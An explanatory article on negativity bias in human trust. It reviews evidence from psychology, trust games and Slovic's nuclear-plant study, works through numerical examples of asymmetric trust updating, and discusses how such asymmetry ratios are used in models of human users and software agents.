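# Negativity bias in human trust: evidence from couples, games and consumers, and its use in models of AI partners

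## What it means to say that trust is lost faster than it is gained

Negativity bias is the tendency to give a bad event more weight than an equally large and equally informative good one. Psychologists have looked for it in memory, moral judgment, marriage and many other areas. In research on trust, it usually appears as the saying that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Engineers who simulate human users, or who build software agents that must deal with one another, have turned the saying into a number, often three to one. But people use the saying to mean several different things, and whether any number can represent it depends on which meaning is intended.

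### Trust, reputation and violation

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not anyone can monitor it. For example, a driver needs trust to leave a car at a garage and agree to pay for whatever it turns out to need, because the driver cannot watch the repair and would learn little by watching. The driver is the trustor and the mechanic is the trustee.

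Under this definition, trust is the willingness to take a risk, not the act of taking it. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. For example, a driver may use a mechanic they distrust because an inspector checks every bill, and a mechanic who overcharges everybody is predictable but not trustworthy. Research on couples emphasizes the expectation more. Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, describes trust as confidence that a partner will care and respond to one's needs, now and later.

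Now suppose the mechanic charges for a new part and leaves the old one in. This is a trust violation, an act or failure by the trustee that falls short of what the trustor expected. *Verbal or Written?* explicitly defines a violation by the trustor's perception, so an honest mistake can be one too. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) adds that even an unproven accusation can damage trust.

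Reputation is what other people know or report about the garage. A newcomer to the town has only that to go on, while a regular customer has their own visits to remember. Some modellers use the word differently. In *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, which models organisations that cooperate and compete at once, Pant and Yu (2025) use "reputation" to mean one partner's stored record of the other's violations. "Trust asymmetry" also has two meanings. Here it means that good and bad events affect trust unequally, but *Vulnerability or resilience?* notes that it can also mean that two parties trust each other to different degrees.

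### How researchers measure trust

Nobody can observe trust directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures in use for trust in machines alone. The most common kind is a rating, such as "How much do you trust this garage, from 1 to 7?" Ratings come closest to reporting the attitude itself, but they only give an order. A 6 means more trust than a 5, but the step between them may be larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4.

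Economists prefer to measure trust by having people risk money. In a trust game, one player starts with, say, $10 and chooses how much of it to send to a second player. The experimenter multiplies that amount, typically by three, and the second player decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, although people who are generous or like taking risks will also send more. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look at whether buyers come back to a seller after a bad experience and how much they pay, but those decisions also depend on prices and on whether there is a better shop.

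The usual behavioural measure of trust in machines is reliance, meaning that a person lets the machine do the task or accepts its advice. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* treats reliance as a proxy that generally rises and falls with trust but also depends on workload and risk. A yes-or-no choice is an especially coarse measure. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same choice with quite different levels of trust. For example, one driver may follow the car's navigation system because it has never failed, while another follows it because the phone map has no signal.

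### Four claims in one saying

At least four claims travel under the saying that trust is lost faster than it is gained:

- One bad event moves trust further than one comparable good event.
- Bad events predict outcomes, such as a breakup or a lost customer, better than good events do.
- Stable relationships contain many more good events than bad ones.
- Lost trust takes longer to restore than it took to build.

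Any one of the four can be true while the other three are false. The garage example shows this, with invented numbers and a trust scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose the town has only one garage, so drivers return whatever happens, and the garage does careless work as often as careful work. A good visit adds 5 points of trust, and a comparable bad visit takes away 10. A driver who starts at 50 reaches 60 after two good visits, drops back to 50 after one bad visit, and returns to 60 after two more good ones. A bad visit moves trust twice as far as a good one, but regaining the lost points takes two visits, the same number it took to gain them. Bad visits don't predict who leaves, because nobody does, and over the years loyal customers have as many bad visits as good ones.

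In the next example, a good visit raises trust by 5 points, a bad visit lowers it by 5, and drivers can switch to a rival garage. All drivers start at 60 and have two good visits during the year. Half of them also have two bad visits and finish at 60, while the other half have six bad visits and finish at 40. At the end of the year, everyone below 50 switches to the rival. The number of bad visits predicts perfectly who switches, even though good and bad visits affect trust equally and the drivers who stayed had one good visit for each bad one. The number of good visits doesn't predict who switches because it was the same for everyone, and an event can predict differences between people only if they differ in how much of it they get.

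For the claim about counts, suppose that 19 in 20 visits to a very competent garage go well, and that a good visit again raises trust by 5 points and a bad one lowers it by 5. Loyal customers have 19 good visits for each bad one, and so do former customers, who all left because they moved to another city. The 19-to-1 ratio reflects how good the mechanics are and doesn't show how heavily a bad visit weighs.

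This case matters because researchers have inferred weights from counts. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) discuss the psychologist John Gottman's proposal that a marriage needs at least five good interactions for each bad one, and conclude from it that bad events are on average about five times as powerful as good ones. By the same reasoning, a bad visit to the competent garage would be 19 times as powerful as a good one, although the example defines the two as equally powerful. The minimum ratio could show the relative weight of bad events if couples stayed together exactly as long as the good outweighed the bad, but someone would have to test that assumption.

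Trust can be slow to restore even when good and bad events of equal size move it equally. In the example of the town with one garage, suppose that each $100 of unexpected benefit or harm moves trust by 10 points. A new driver arrives with trust of 60 and no evidence about the mechanic. One good visit, worth $100, raises trust to 70. Then the mechanic overcharges by $300, and trust falls to 40. The driver now needs three good visits of $100 each to get back to 70, a level that first took only one. Recovery takes longer because the overcharge was three times the size of a good visit and because the driver had granted the first 60 points without evidence. Kim and colleagues give this starting trust as one reason why repair may be harder than building, since people begin by assuming that others are trustworthy and a violation can push trust below that initial level. *Are you willing to forgive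 generative AI doctors?* applies the same argument to health advice from AI.

How long restoration takes also depends on how it is defined. Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, count any rise in trust above its post-violation level as repair, and a return to its pre-violation level as complete repair. The overcharged driver's trust is partly repaired after one good visit and completely repaired after three.

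Even careful authors conflate different claims about losing and gaining trust. *Interacting with fallible AI* says that trust falls more quickly after unmet expectations "than it takes to (re-)gain trust", which combines the effect of an event with the time needed for recovery. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* concludes directly from the greater impact of negative information that trust is more easily lost than built. That conclusion may well be right in many settings, but it also depends on how often good and bad information arrives and on the starting level of trust.

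### The asymmetry ratio

Only the claim about single events can yield a number for a model. That number is the asymmetry ratio, which is the fall in trust after a bad event divided by the rise after a comparable good one. In the one-garage town with gains of 5 and losses of 10, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the fall and the rise are equal, and a ratio below 1 means good events move trust further.

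Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, uses the same phrase to compare the total trust lost over a simulated run with the total gained. This comparison can give the opposite result from a comparison of single events. If ten good visits each add 5 points and one bad visit removes 10, the ratio of loss to gain is 2 per event but 0.2 over the run.

The ratio of trust lost per bad event to trust gained per good event means little unless the events are equal in size. In the garage example, we can compare a driver whom the mechanic overcharges by $200 with one who gets $200 of work for free. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, observe that such comparisons need a common measure, usually money, which limits where they can be made. Nobody can say how large a kindness must be to equal a betrayal. Even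 equal sums may not be equally informative, since overcharging may reveal more about a mechanic's character than free work does. A ratio above 1 therefore shows asymmetric updating, which may or may not be a bias.

The study also needs a neutral control group. Suppose three groups of drivers start with an average trust score of 60. After a good visit the average is 63, and after a bad visit it is 52, so the loss appears to be about 2.7 times the gain. But the third group, whose visit was uneventful, has dropped to 58, perhaps because any repair bill is annoying. Compared with that group, the good visit raised trust by 5 points and the bad visit lowered it by 6, a ratio of only 1.2.

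Rozin and Royzman mention that researchers can avoid the problem of scaling by showing that a bad event has an effect while the corresponding good event has none. This can be good evidence for the direction of the asymmetry but not for its size, because calculating the ratio of the bad effect to the good one would require dividing by zero.

### Room on the scale and the starting level

Someone who rates their trust at 6 on a 7-point scale can raise that rating by only 1 point but lower it by 5. If a good event and a bad event would each change this person's trust by the equivalent of 3 points, the researcher records a rise of 1 and a fall of 3. This three-to-one ratio is a ceiling effect, produced entirely by the scale. For a person who starts at 2, the same two events produce a rise of 3 and a fall of 1, which is a floor effect. Only a person who starts at 4 has equal room in both directions.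 A group average of 4 doesn't mean that each member has equal room, since half the group might be at 1 and the other half at 7.

Behaviour has ceilings too. A player who already sends $8 out of $10 can send at most $2 more but up to $8 less. A person who relies on a machine every time cannot rely on it more often, so any change must be a decrease.

The meaning of the scale's lowest point also matters. Rempel distinguishes low trust, where one has no idea what the other person will do, from distrust, where one confidently expects harm. A scale that runs from "no trust" to "complete trust" may not record a change from low trust to distrust. If a driver has already given the lowest rating and then discovers a fraud, the scale will show no further loss of trust.

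The starting level would matter even with a perfect instrument. Many models move trust after each event by a fixed fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome, and modellers call this fraction the learning rate. Let trust *T* run from 0 to 1, with a good outcome counting as 1 and a bad outcome as 0, and let the learning rate be 0.2 for both. At *T* = 0.8 a good event closes a fifth of a gap of 0.2 and adds 0.04, while a bad event takes away a fifth of 0.8, or 0.16. The asymmetry ratio is 4. At *T* = 0.5 it is 1, and at *T* = 0.2 it is one quarter. In general,

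asymmetry ratio = (learning rate for bad events ÷ learning rate for good events) × *T* ÷ (1 − *T*).

When the rates for good and bad events are equal, the rule has no negativity bias, but a trusting person still loses trust faster than they gain it because a bad outcome is further from what they expected than a good one. A study that reports a ratio without the starting level of trust is therefore incomplete. If a modeller sets the rate for bad events at a fixed multiple of the rate for good ones, the asymmetry ratio equals that multiple only when trust is at the midpoint.

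### Predicting people and designing agents

Some modellers use the finding to predict how people will trust a machine. Kalluri, for example, simulates teams of people and robots so that an organisation can spot too much or too little trust before it deploys the robots. To be accurate, such a model has to match how much faster people actually lose trust than gain it. If the estimate of that difference came from volunteers who all started near the top of a trust scale, the model will probably exaggerate how far trust falls among users who start out sceptical.

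Others want to decide how an artificial agent should trust its partners. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training software agents that both cooperate and compete, includes a trust score that erodes three times as fast as it builds. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) makes it a design rule that reputation must be slower to earn than to lose, while acknowledging that the human asymmetry is not universal. The rule is meant to make a system hard to manipulate, and it could do so even if people gained and lost trust at the same rate. Similarly, a three-to-one ratio could describe people accurately and still be a poor setting for an agent. An agent that drops partners quickly loses less to cheats, but it also loses honest partners who failed once by bad luck. Whether it benefits overall depends on the partners it meets.

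## Explanations of the asymmetry: bias, informative evidence and missing experience

Suppose a study finds that a bad event lowers trust three times as much as a comparable good event raises it. Whether that ratio would hold in another setting depends on what caused it. If people give extra weight to anything bad, the ratio should be about the same for mechanics, spouses and machines. If the bad events in the study revealed more about the partners than the good events did, the ratio should vary with the partner. People can also end up distrustful even if good and bad events affect their trust equally, because they avoid a partner they have wrongly judged untrustworthy and never discover the mistake.

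### The case for a general bias

Baumeister and colleagues make the broadest case that bad events have stronger effects than good ones, reviewing evidence on moods, health, learning, first impressions and other areas. In one diary study they cite, by Sheldon, Ryan and Reis, a bad day also lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. They also cite Bolster and Springbett, who studied how job interviewers changed their decisions as they learned more about a candidate. Interviewers who leaned toward hiring needed only 3.8 unfavourable items to switch to rejection, while those who leaned toward rejection needed 8.8 favourable items to switch to hiring.

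The reviewers offer an evolutionary explanation. Ignoring a danger even once can be fatal, while missing an opportunity may only lead to regret, so natural selection should favour animals that attend more closely to threats. They admit that this argument is speculative. They also looked for exceptions, which would have helped them build a more detailed theory, but found no area of life in which good events consistently had more power. In a later interview with the British Psychological Society, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the reviewers said that no genuine exception had turned up since.

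Agreement across so many areas is good evidence for the direction of the effect but little evidence for its size. Baumeister and colleagues started from about a hundred replies to an e-mail they had sent to fellow psychologists and did not search the literature systematically. They favored breadth over the strength of individual studies and did not pool the results into an average.

Rozin and Royzman divide negativity bias into four components:

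- Negative potency: a bad event has more force than a good one of the same objective size, so losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good.
- Steeper negative gradients: as an event comes closer in time or space, a bad one gains force faster than a good one.
- Negativity dominance: people judge a mixture of good and bad as worse than the sum of its parts. For example, someone may find losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, and still dislike the two together.
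- Negative differentiation: people have more varied concepts and responses for bad things. Rozin and Royzman list more than thirty words for kinds of pain but only 14 for kinds of pleasure.

Negative potency would raise the asymmetry ratio for single events. Negativity dominance matters for partners with a mixed record, as most have. Rozin and Royzman cite a study by Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis that found no negativity bias when it compared people with only good qualities to people with only bad ones. They conclude that, in judgements of character, the bias appears mainly when good and bad qualities are mixed. If they are right, an experiment that shows each participant a single good or bad act should find less asymmetry than one in which a partner fails after several successes.

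The gradients suggest that the asymmetry also depends on how strong the good and bad signals are. Rozin and Royzman describe work by the psychologist John Cacioppo and colleagues in which bad outweighs good only when both are strong, while very weak good and bad signals combine to leave a slightly favourable impression. A mechanic who finishes ten minutes late might then lose no more trust than one who finishes ten minutes early gains, even if fraud reduces trust far more than generosity increases it.

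The strength of the negativity bias also varies between people. *Focusing on the positive or the negative* compared people who see themselves mainly as individuals with people who see themselves mainly through their relationships (an interdependent self-view). In its first study, interdependent people changed their impression of someone more when that person improved than when they got worse. In its second, which used written descriptions of behaviour, interdependence reduced the negativity bias but did not reverse it. The bias could still come from an innate tendency, but only one that experience or culture can weaken.

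### Bad events as better evidence

A rival explanation is that bad events often deserve more weight because they are more diagnostic, meaning that they better distinguish trustworthy parties from untrustworthy ones. A dishonest mechanic does honest work on most days, if only to stay in business, so an honest repair is weak evidence that the mechanic is honest. An invented fault is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest mechanics hardly ever invent one.

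In 1986, the psychologists Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park asked people how many instances of behaviour it would take to confirm or disconfirm that someone had each of 150 traits, ranging from highly favourable to highly unfavourable. About ten people made each kind of judgement. According to Baumeister and colleagues, the more favourable a trait was, the more instances it took to confirm (a correlation of 0.71) and the fewer it took to disconfirm (−0.70). People thus expect a reputation for honesty to be harder to earn and easier to lose than one for dishonesty. But the participants were estimating how much evidence they would need, not changing their minds about anyone. The correlations also measure only how consistent the pattern is across traits, so they can't be used to work out how many honest acts would offset one lie.

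John Skowronski and Donal Carlston explained the pattern by people's expectations. People expect an honest person to tell the truth almost always, but know that liars often tell the truth too. One lie therefore counts heavily against a person's honesty, while one true statement is only weak evidence for it. For ability, the expectations are reversed. People expect a clever person to do something stupid sometimes, but don't expect a stupid person to do something brilliant. As they predicted, dishonest acts affected people's judgements more than honest ones in their experiments, and clever acts more than stupid ones. In Rozin and Royzman's summary, someone who acts very cleverly once and stupidly three times still seems intelligent.

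Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose trustworthy partners keep 95% of their promises and untrustworthy partners keep 50%. A trustor meets a new partner and considers the two types equally likely, so the odds that the partner is trustworthy are 1 to 1. Each event multiplies those odds by its probability under the trustworthy type divided by its probability under the untrustworthy type:

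- After a kept promise, the odds are 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 to 1, and the probability that the partner is trustworthy rises from 0.5 to 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.66.
- After a broken promise, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.09.

The fall is about 2.6 times the rise. Like the ratios in the garage examples, this figure depends on the starting level of trust. Taking the logarithm of the odds removes this dependence because it turns multiplication into addition. A kept promise always adds ln 1.9, or 0.64, to the log-odds, and a broken one always subtracts ln 10, or 2.30. The ratio is about 3.6 to 1, so it takes four kept promises to make up for one broken one, even though this trustor has no negativity bias.

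The trustor also does not become more distrustful on average. From even odds, the chance that the partner keeps the promise is 72.5%, halfway between 95% and 50%. Trust therefore rises by 0.155 with probability 0.725 and falls by 0.409 with probability 0.275, so the smaller but more frequent rises exactly offset the falls. A trustor with a real bias would come to trust partners less than their records justify, when averaged over many partners.

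Now suppose the task is to find an intermittent electrical fault in a car. Good mechanics find it half the time, and poor ones 5% of the time. A success multiplies the odds that the mechanic is good by 10 (0.50 ÷ 0.05), while a failure multiplies them by about 0.53 (0.50 ÷ 0.95). The table compares this case with the example of promises and a third case with equally strong evidence in both directions. Each row starts from a probability of 0.5.

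| Success rate of good and poor partners | Probability of a good partner after a success | After a failure | Size of the fall divided by the rise, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 50% | 0.66 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% and 5% | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

These numbers reproduce the two kinds of judgement that Skowronski and Carlston described. With the fault-finding rates, a mechanic who succeeds once and fails three times has a 0.59 probability of being good. With the promise rates, a partner who keeps three promises and breaks one has only a 0.41 probability of being trustworthy.

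The middle row can be used to tell a bias from a sensible reading of the evidence. If people know that good partners succeed 75% of the time and poor ones 25%, a success and a failure are equally informative. Someone who only follows the evidence will raise their trust after a success as much as they lower it after a failure, while someone with a negativity bias will still change it more after a failure. Questionnaires such as the one in Slovic's study, which asked people how various news items would change their trust, don't fix these rates, so their results fit either explanation.

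Several studies have tested whether the amount of evidence people demand depends on how common the behaviour is. Moore, Behrends and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes*, had participants estimate how often people in general behave in line with a trait. The frequency of the behaviour appeared to determine how much evidence Rothbart and Park's participants had wanted, because it shaped what they expected of someone with the trait. Without such estimates, one could make the diagnosticity explanation fit any result by assuming suitable rates. Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, found that the negativity effect also depends on the content of the trait. It was strong for traits of warmth but reduced or absent for traits of competence.

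Even among reputations for character or manner, some may be more fragile than others. *Keeping up impressions* gives the example of Marcos, who seemed nice at a first meeting, and Ella, who seemed outgoing. If he is somewhat argumentative at the second meeting and she is a bit reserved, he may lose his reputation faster than she loses hers, because people expect a nice person to be nice very regularly.

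How often people revise good and bad impressions also depends on how many of each they form. Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White (2022), in *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self*, asked undergraduates how often they had changed their minds about other people on 133 traits. The students reported revising good impressions more often than bad ones. This is partly because bad behaviour is rarer and more diagnostic, but also because people form more good impressions. Someone who considers 90 acquaintances honest and 10 dishonest, and is wrong about a tenth of each group, will be disappointed nine times and pleasantly surprised once. The students were also relying on memory, and painful changes may be easier to recall.

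Diagnosticity probably doesn't explain everything. Baumeister and colleagues cite an experiment by Martijn, Spears and colleagues that combined moral traits with traits of ability, such as corrupt but clever. It confirmed the effect of diagnosticity, but any bad trait, including stupidity, made the overall impression worse than the average of the individual traits. In an earlier study, Skowronski and Carlston asked participants to predict future behaviour instead. That measure is closer to trust, which involves predicting what a partner will do, although a general dislike could also make someone less willing to depend on a partner.

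Rozin and Royzman object that heroism is as rare and revealing as murder, yet people don't treat one as cancelling the other. In a survey of a few hundred psychology students, the median answer was that a murderer would have to save 25 lives, on separate occasions and at personal risk each time, to be forgiven for one killing. This is stronger evidence about moral debt than about trust, because forgiveness concerns what the murderer deserves. A person could accept that the murderer's rescues were brave and still not know whether the murderer would kill again.

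### Loss aversion and betrayal aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses, on average, about 1.96 times as heavily as gains. Rozin and Royzman consider the effect most robust when people give up an object they own, often demanding about twice what others would pay for it. Their own unpublished data did not reliably show the effect for simple gains and losses of cash, and they suspect that money encourages people to calculate.

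The average near two measures how strongly people feel about losses relative to gains, not how much they learn from them, so it does not directly give a ratio for a model of trust. Someone who loses $100 on a fair coin toss may feel twice as bad as a winner feels good, but neither has learned anything about the coin. Conversely, a mechanic who steals one dollar causes hardly any loss but may destroy a customer's trust. Loss aversion could produce a similar ratio in trust if people judged partners by how each event felt instead of what it revealed, but a study of gambles cannot test that assumption.

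Betrayal aversion concerns trust more directly. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other gamble. Each decision-maker could take a sure $10 or accept a risk that paid either $15 or $8. They stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would accept the risk. If the actual probability was at least that high, they took the risk, and otherwise they received the $10. Since they could not influence the actual probability, they had no reason to misstate their minimum.

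The experiment had three versions, with different participants in each. In the decision problem, chance determined the outcome and no one else was involved. In the risky dictator game, chance still determined the outcome, but a second person also received $15 in the good outcome or $22 in the bad one. In the trust game, the payoffs were the same, but the second person chose the outcome and could gain $7 by betraying the decision-maker. A person who cares only about average winnings would accept any probability of the good outcome above 0.29. The mean minimum probability that participants would accept was 0.37 in the decision problem, 0.32 in the risky dictator game and 0.54 in the trust game.

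Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people suffer an additional, non-monetary loss when a person rather than chance causes the bad outcome. Their figures can be used to estimate its size. If someone values every dollar equally and is indifferent between a sure $10 and a 0.54 chance of $15 when a person decides the outcome, the bad outcome must be worth about $4.10 to them, since 0.54 × $15 + 0.46 × $4.10 is about $10. When chance decides, the indifference point is 0.32, and the same calculation gives about $7.60. Betrayal would then make the $8 received in the bad outcome feel about $3.50 smaller. This estimate is very approximate because each version had only about thirty decision-makers.

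Participants in the experiment made one decision about a stranger, before anybody had betrayed them. They set a higher requirement for taking the risk, but the experiment does not measure how far trust falls after a betrayal. A trustor with this requirement could still learn equally from good and bad events.

Other experiments also make it doubtful that dread of betrayal usually keeps people from trusting. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two studies in which people could keep $5 or hand it to a stranger, for whom it became $20. The stranger could then return $10 or nothing. Participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, but said they would need a 62% or 75% chance of winning to gamble $5 for $10. By their own figures, only 30% should have handed over the money, but 64% and 56% did.

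Betrayal aversion predicts the opposite, that people will be warier of a person than of an equivalent gamble. Dunning and colleagues think people feel they ought to trust, because refusing would insult the partner's character. The difference in method might explain the conflict. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants named the minimum share of trustworthy people they would accept in a group, which insults nobody in particular, whereas keeping the $5 means turning down one specific person.

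### Missing experience

In those two studies, 79% and 90% of partners returned money, far more than people had expected. People might remain so pessimistic partly because they see how a partner behaves only if they trust that partner first. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues summarise 2005 work by Jerker Denrell on how people sample experience, which indicates that bad impressions tend to last because they reduce further contact.

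This can leave lasting distrust even when good and bad events move trust equally. Suppose 125 drivers try a garage that does good work on four visits out of five. Each driver starts with a trust score of 50 out of 100. A good visit adds 10 points, a bad one subtracts 10, and drivers go elsewhere once their score falls below 50.

After one visit, 25 drivers have had a bad experience. Their trust is 40 and they don't come back. The other 100 return with trust of 60. On the second visit, 20 of them have a bad experience and drop to 50, which is still enough to return, and 80 rise to 70. On the third visit, 4 of the 20 have another bad experience and leave with trust of 40. Of the 125 drivers, 29 now distrust a good garage and will continue to. If the first 25 had gone back for two more visits, 16 of them would have had two good experiences and finished with trust of 60.

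Undeserved trust corrects itself, because a driver who has a lucky first visit to a bad garage returns and learns from further visits that it is bad. Selective experience therefore preserves undeserved distrust but not undeserved trust, even though each visit in the example has an asymmetry ratio of exactly 1. If a survey of the drivers years later found that bad first visits had much more lasting effects than good ones, a researcher might wrongly infer that drivers weigh bad visits more heavily.

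If missing experience causes the distrust, showing people how the partners they rejected would have behaved should reduce it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this in 2010. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided which of them to trust with money. Some participants learned how every stranger had behaved, while others learned this only for the strangers they had trusted. The first group became less cynical than the second. Dunning and colleagues report that raising people's expectations in this way also led them to trust more and earn more money.

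The explanation depends on people being free to leave. People who have to use the only garage in town, or continue with the same partner in an experiment, keep receiving evidence and can correct a bad first impression. When people can leave, treating negative evidence as more diagnostic makes the problem worse. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues cite research by Prager and others in which people stopped gathering information sooner after something negative because they considered it more revealing. Each decision to stop may be reasonable, but together these decisions may leave many good partners with bad reputations.

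### When caution is the cheaper mistake

People may also avoid a partner they think is probably honest because they would lose more if they were wrong than they would gain if they were right. Suppose an unfamiliar garage would save a driver $50 if it is honest and cost $450 if it is not. The expected saving exceeds the expected cost only if the probability of honesty is above 450 ÷ (450 + 50), or 0.9. A driver who puts that probability at 0.8 should stay away, and will probably miss a bargain, but has not misjudged the garage.

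This could also explain part of the hiring result. Baumeister and colleagues point out that hiring a bad employee may cost more than turning away a good one. If interviewers want to be 90% sure before they hire, a few unfavourable items are enough to change a yes to a no, while it takes many favourable ones to change a no to a yes. The difference between 3.8 and 8.8 items therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each unfavourable item counts more than twice as much as a favourable one.

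In error management theory, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss go further and propose that such caution evolved as part of judgement itself. When one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than another, natural selection can favour a mind that makes the less harmful mistake too often. For example, people need little evidence to suspect that someone has a contagious disease and much more to believe that someone doesn't, because avoiding a healthy person does less harm than catching an illness. A person with such a bias would have inaccurate beliefs as well as a high standard for acting on them.

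In *A Cognitive Theory of Trust*, Hill and O'Hara apply the theory to trust and expect people to trust too much when the stakes are small and too little when they are large, as when a parent decides whether to leave a baby with an acquaintance. Early humans lived in small groups, where a stranger was likely to become a neighbour and refusing to cooperate could waste a valuable relationship, so Hill and O'Hara do not conclude that people should always lean toward suspicion. They present their prediction as a plausible hypothesis that still needs testing.

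The $5 experiments only partly fit the theory. People handed money to strangers more readily than their estimates of strangers' trustworthiness justified, as the theory predicts for small stakes. But those estimates were too pessimistic, and an evolved bias toward trusting strangers with small sums should have made them too optimistic.

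## Studies that ask people how news would change their trust

### Slovic's nuclear power plant

Much of the research on whether trust is easier to lose than to gain goes back to one questionnaire. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) reported how 103 college students rated 45 hypothetical news events about a nuclear power plant. For each event, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management and rated the size of the change from 1 to 7. According to Slovic's (1998) description of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, the students imagined the plant in their own community and rated each event as though it were the only one.

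In Slovic's study, 50.0% of students gave a 6 or a 7 to the news that people living near the plant were in worse health than average, but only 18.3% did so for the news that their health was better than average. The highest figure for a good event was 38.4%, for a citizens' board with the power to close the plant.

Some modellers have cited the paper for a three-to-one rate, but it doesn't report how fast trust falls or rises. Dividing 50.0 by 18.3 gives 2.7, but that ratio compares how many students gave the top rating. Suppose ten students rate two pieces of news. Five give the bad news a 6 and five give it a 5, while two give the good news a 6 and eight give it a 5. Two and a half times as many students give the bad news the top rating, but the average ratings are close, at 5.5 and 5.2.

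Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed Slovic's data, averaging all the ratings. Bad events lowered trust by 4.73 and good events raised it by 3.07. The difference was very consistent across students (partial eta squared of 0.45, large by the usual conventions), but bad events had only about 1.5 times the effect of good ones.

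Even that figure depends on which events Slovic chose. The most damaging ones included falsified records and employees drunk on the job, and the list of good events has no obvious counterpart to either. Closely matched good and bad events sometimes both had small effects. For example, the students hardly cared whether the plant gave to local charities. A list with fewer scandals would have produced a lower ratio from the same students.

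Slovic attributed the result to more than a bias. He remarked that rare events are more informative, which is the diagnosticity explanation. He also pointed out that accidents and lies are distinct incidents, while good management, such as a day of safe operation, is hard to divide into events that can be counted.

The students also predicted how they would react to made-up news about an imaginary plant, so the study did not measure actual changes in trust. A student who had often heard that trust is easily destroyed could have based their ratings on that idea.

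### Single incidents and standing policies

Slovic's list mixed two kinds of news. Some items described a single incident, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and others described a policy, such as careful selection and training of employees. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, compared the two kinds. They then ran a second study with new items written to make the distinction clearer. It was small, with about 36 participants, judging by the statistical tests. The averages below are for nuclear power, and the last column divides the fall in trust by the rise.

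| Items | Fall in trust after bad news | Rise in trust after good news | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's incidents (scale up to 7) | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's policies (scale up to 7) | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New incidents (scale up to 3) | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New policies (scale up to 3) | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

Most of the asymmetry thus comes from incidents, mainly because single good incidents raised trust so little. White and Eiser had expected policies to matter more than incidents generally, since a policy covers many occasions. This was true of good news in both studies, but among Slovic's bad items, incidents did more damage than policies. One possible reason is that even a single falsified record suggests that the managers tolerate falsification.

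For a model that updates trust after every interaction, the relevant rows are those for incidents, where bad news counts about twice as much as good. A partner's announcement of a binding rule about its own conduct is closer to the policies in the table, for which good news counts as much as bad or almost as much.

Some errors don't lower trust. In another study that Eiser and White describe, about 64 people read descriptions of eight incidents at a nuclear plant. The managers detected a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that all was well, and in each case they were either open about it or not. Trust rose after the open false alarm, in which managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. It rose even more than after managers openly reported a real danger they had detected. Overall, trust changed by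 an average of −0.19 after correct judgements and −0.39 after incorrect ones, which was not a reliable difference. Openness mattered much more, with an average change of +0.22 when managers were open and −0.80 when they were not.

The only incident that reduced trust severely was a missed danger that the managers did not disclose. Trust fell much less when they admitted ignoring signs of corrosion and causing a toxic release. An experimenter who classed all errors as bad events would have averaged an incident that counted against the managers with one that counted in their favor. Eiser and White caution that people read about only one incident at a time and might not tolerate a series of false alarms.

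### Prior attitudes and the type of hazard

Many people already distrusted nuclear power in the early 1990s. Students who shared that distrust might have accepted bad news about a plant and dismissed good news as public relations. Psychologists call this tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs confirmatory bias, and Slovic recognised that earlier trust or distrust affects how people interpret events. His result might therefore reflect attitudes to one industry rather than the weight of bad news in general.

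*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food supply. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both bad and good news. That alone doesn't show that they weighed the news differently, because they started with less trust and would have ended with less even if everyone's trust had moved by the same amount. Better evidence comes from the nuclear survey, where people with little trust in the industry judged bad news to be more informative than good news, and also more informative than trusting people judged it to be.

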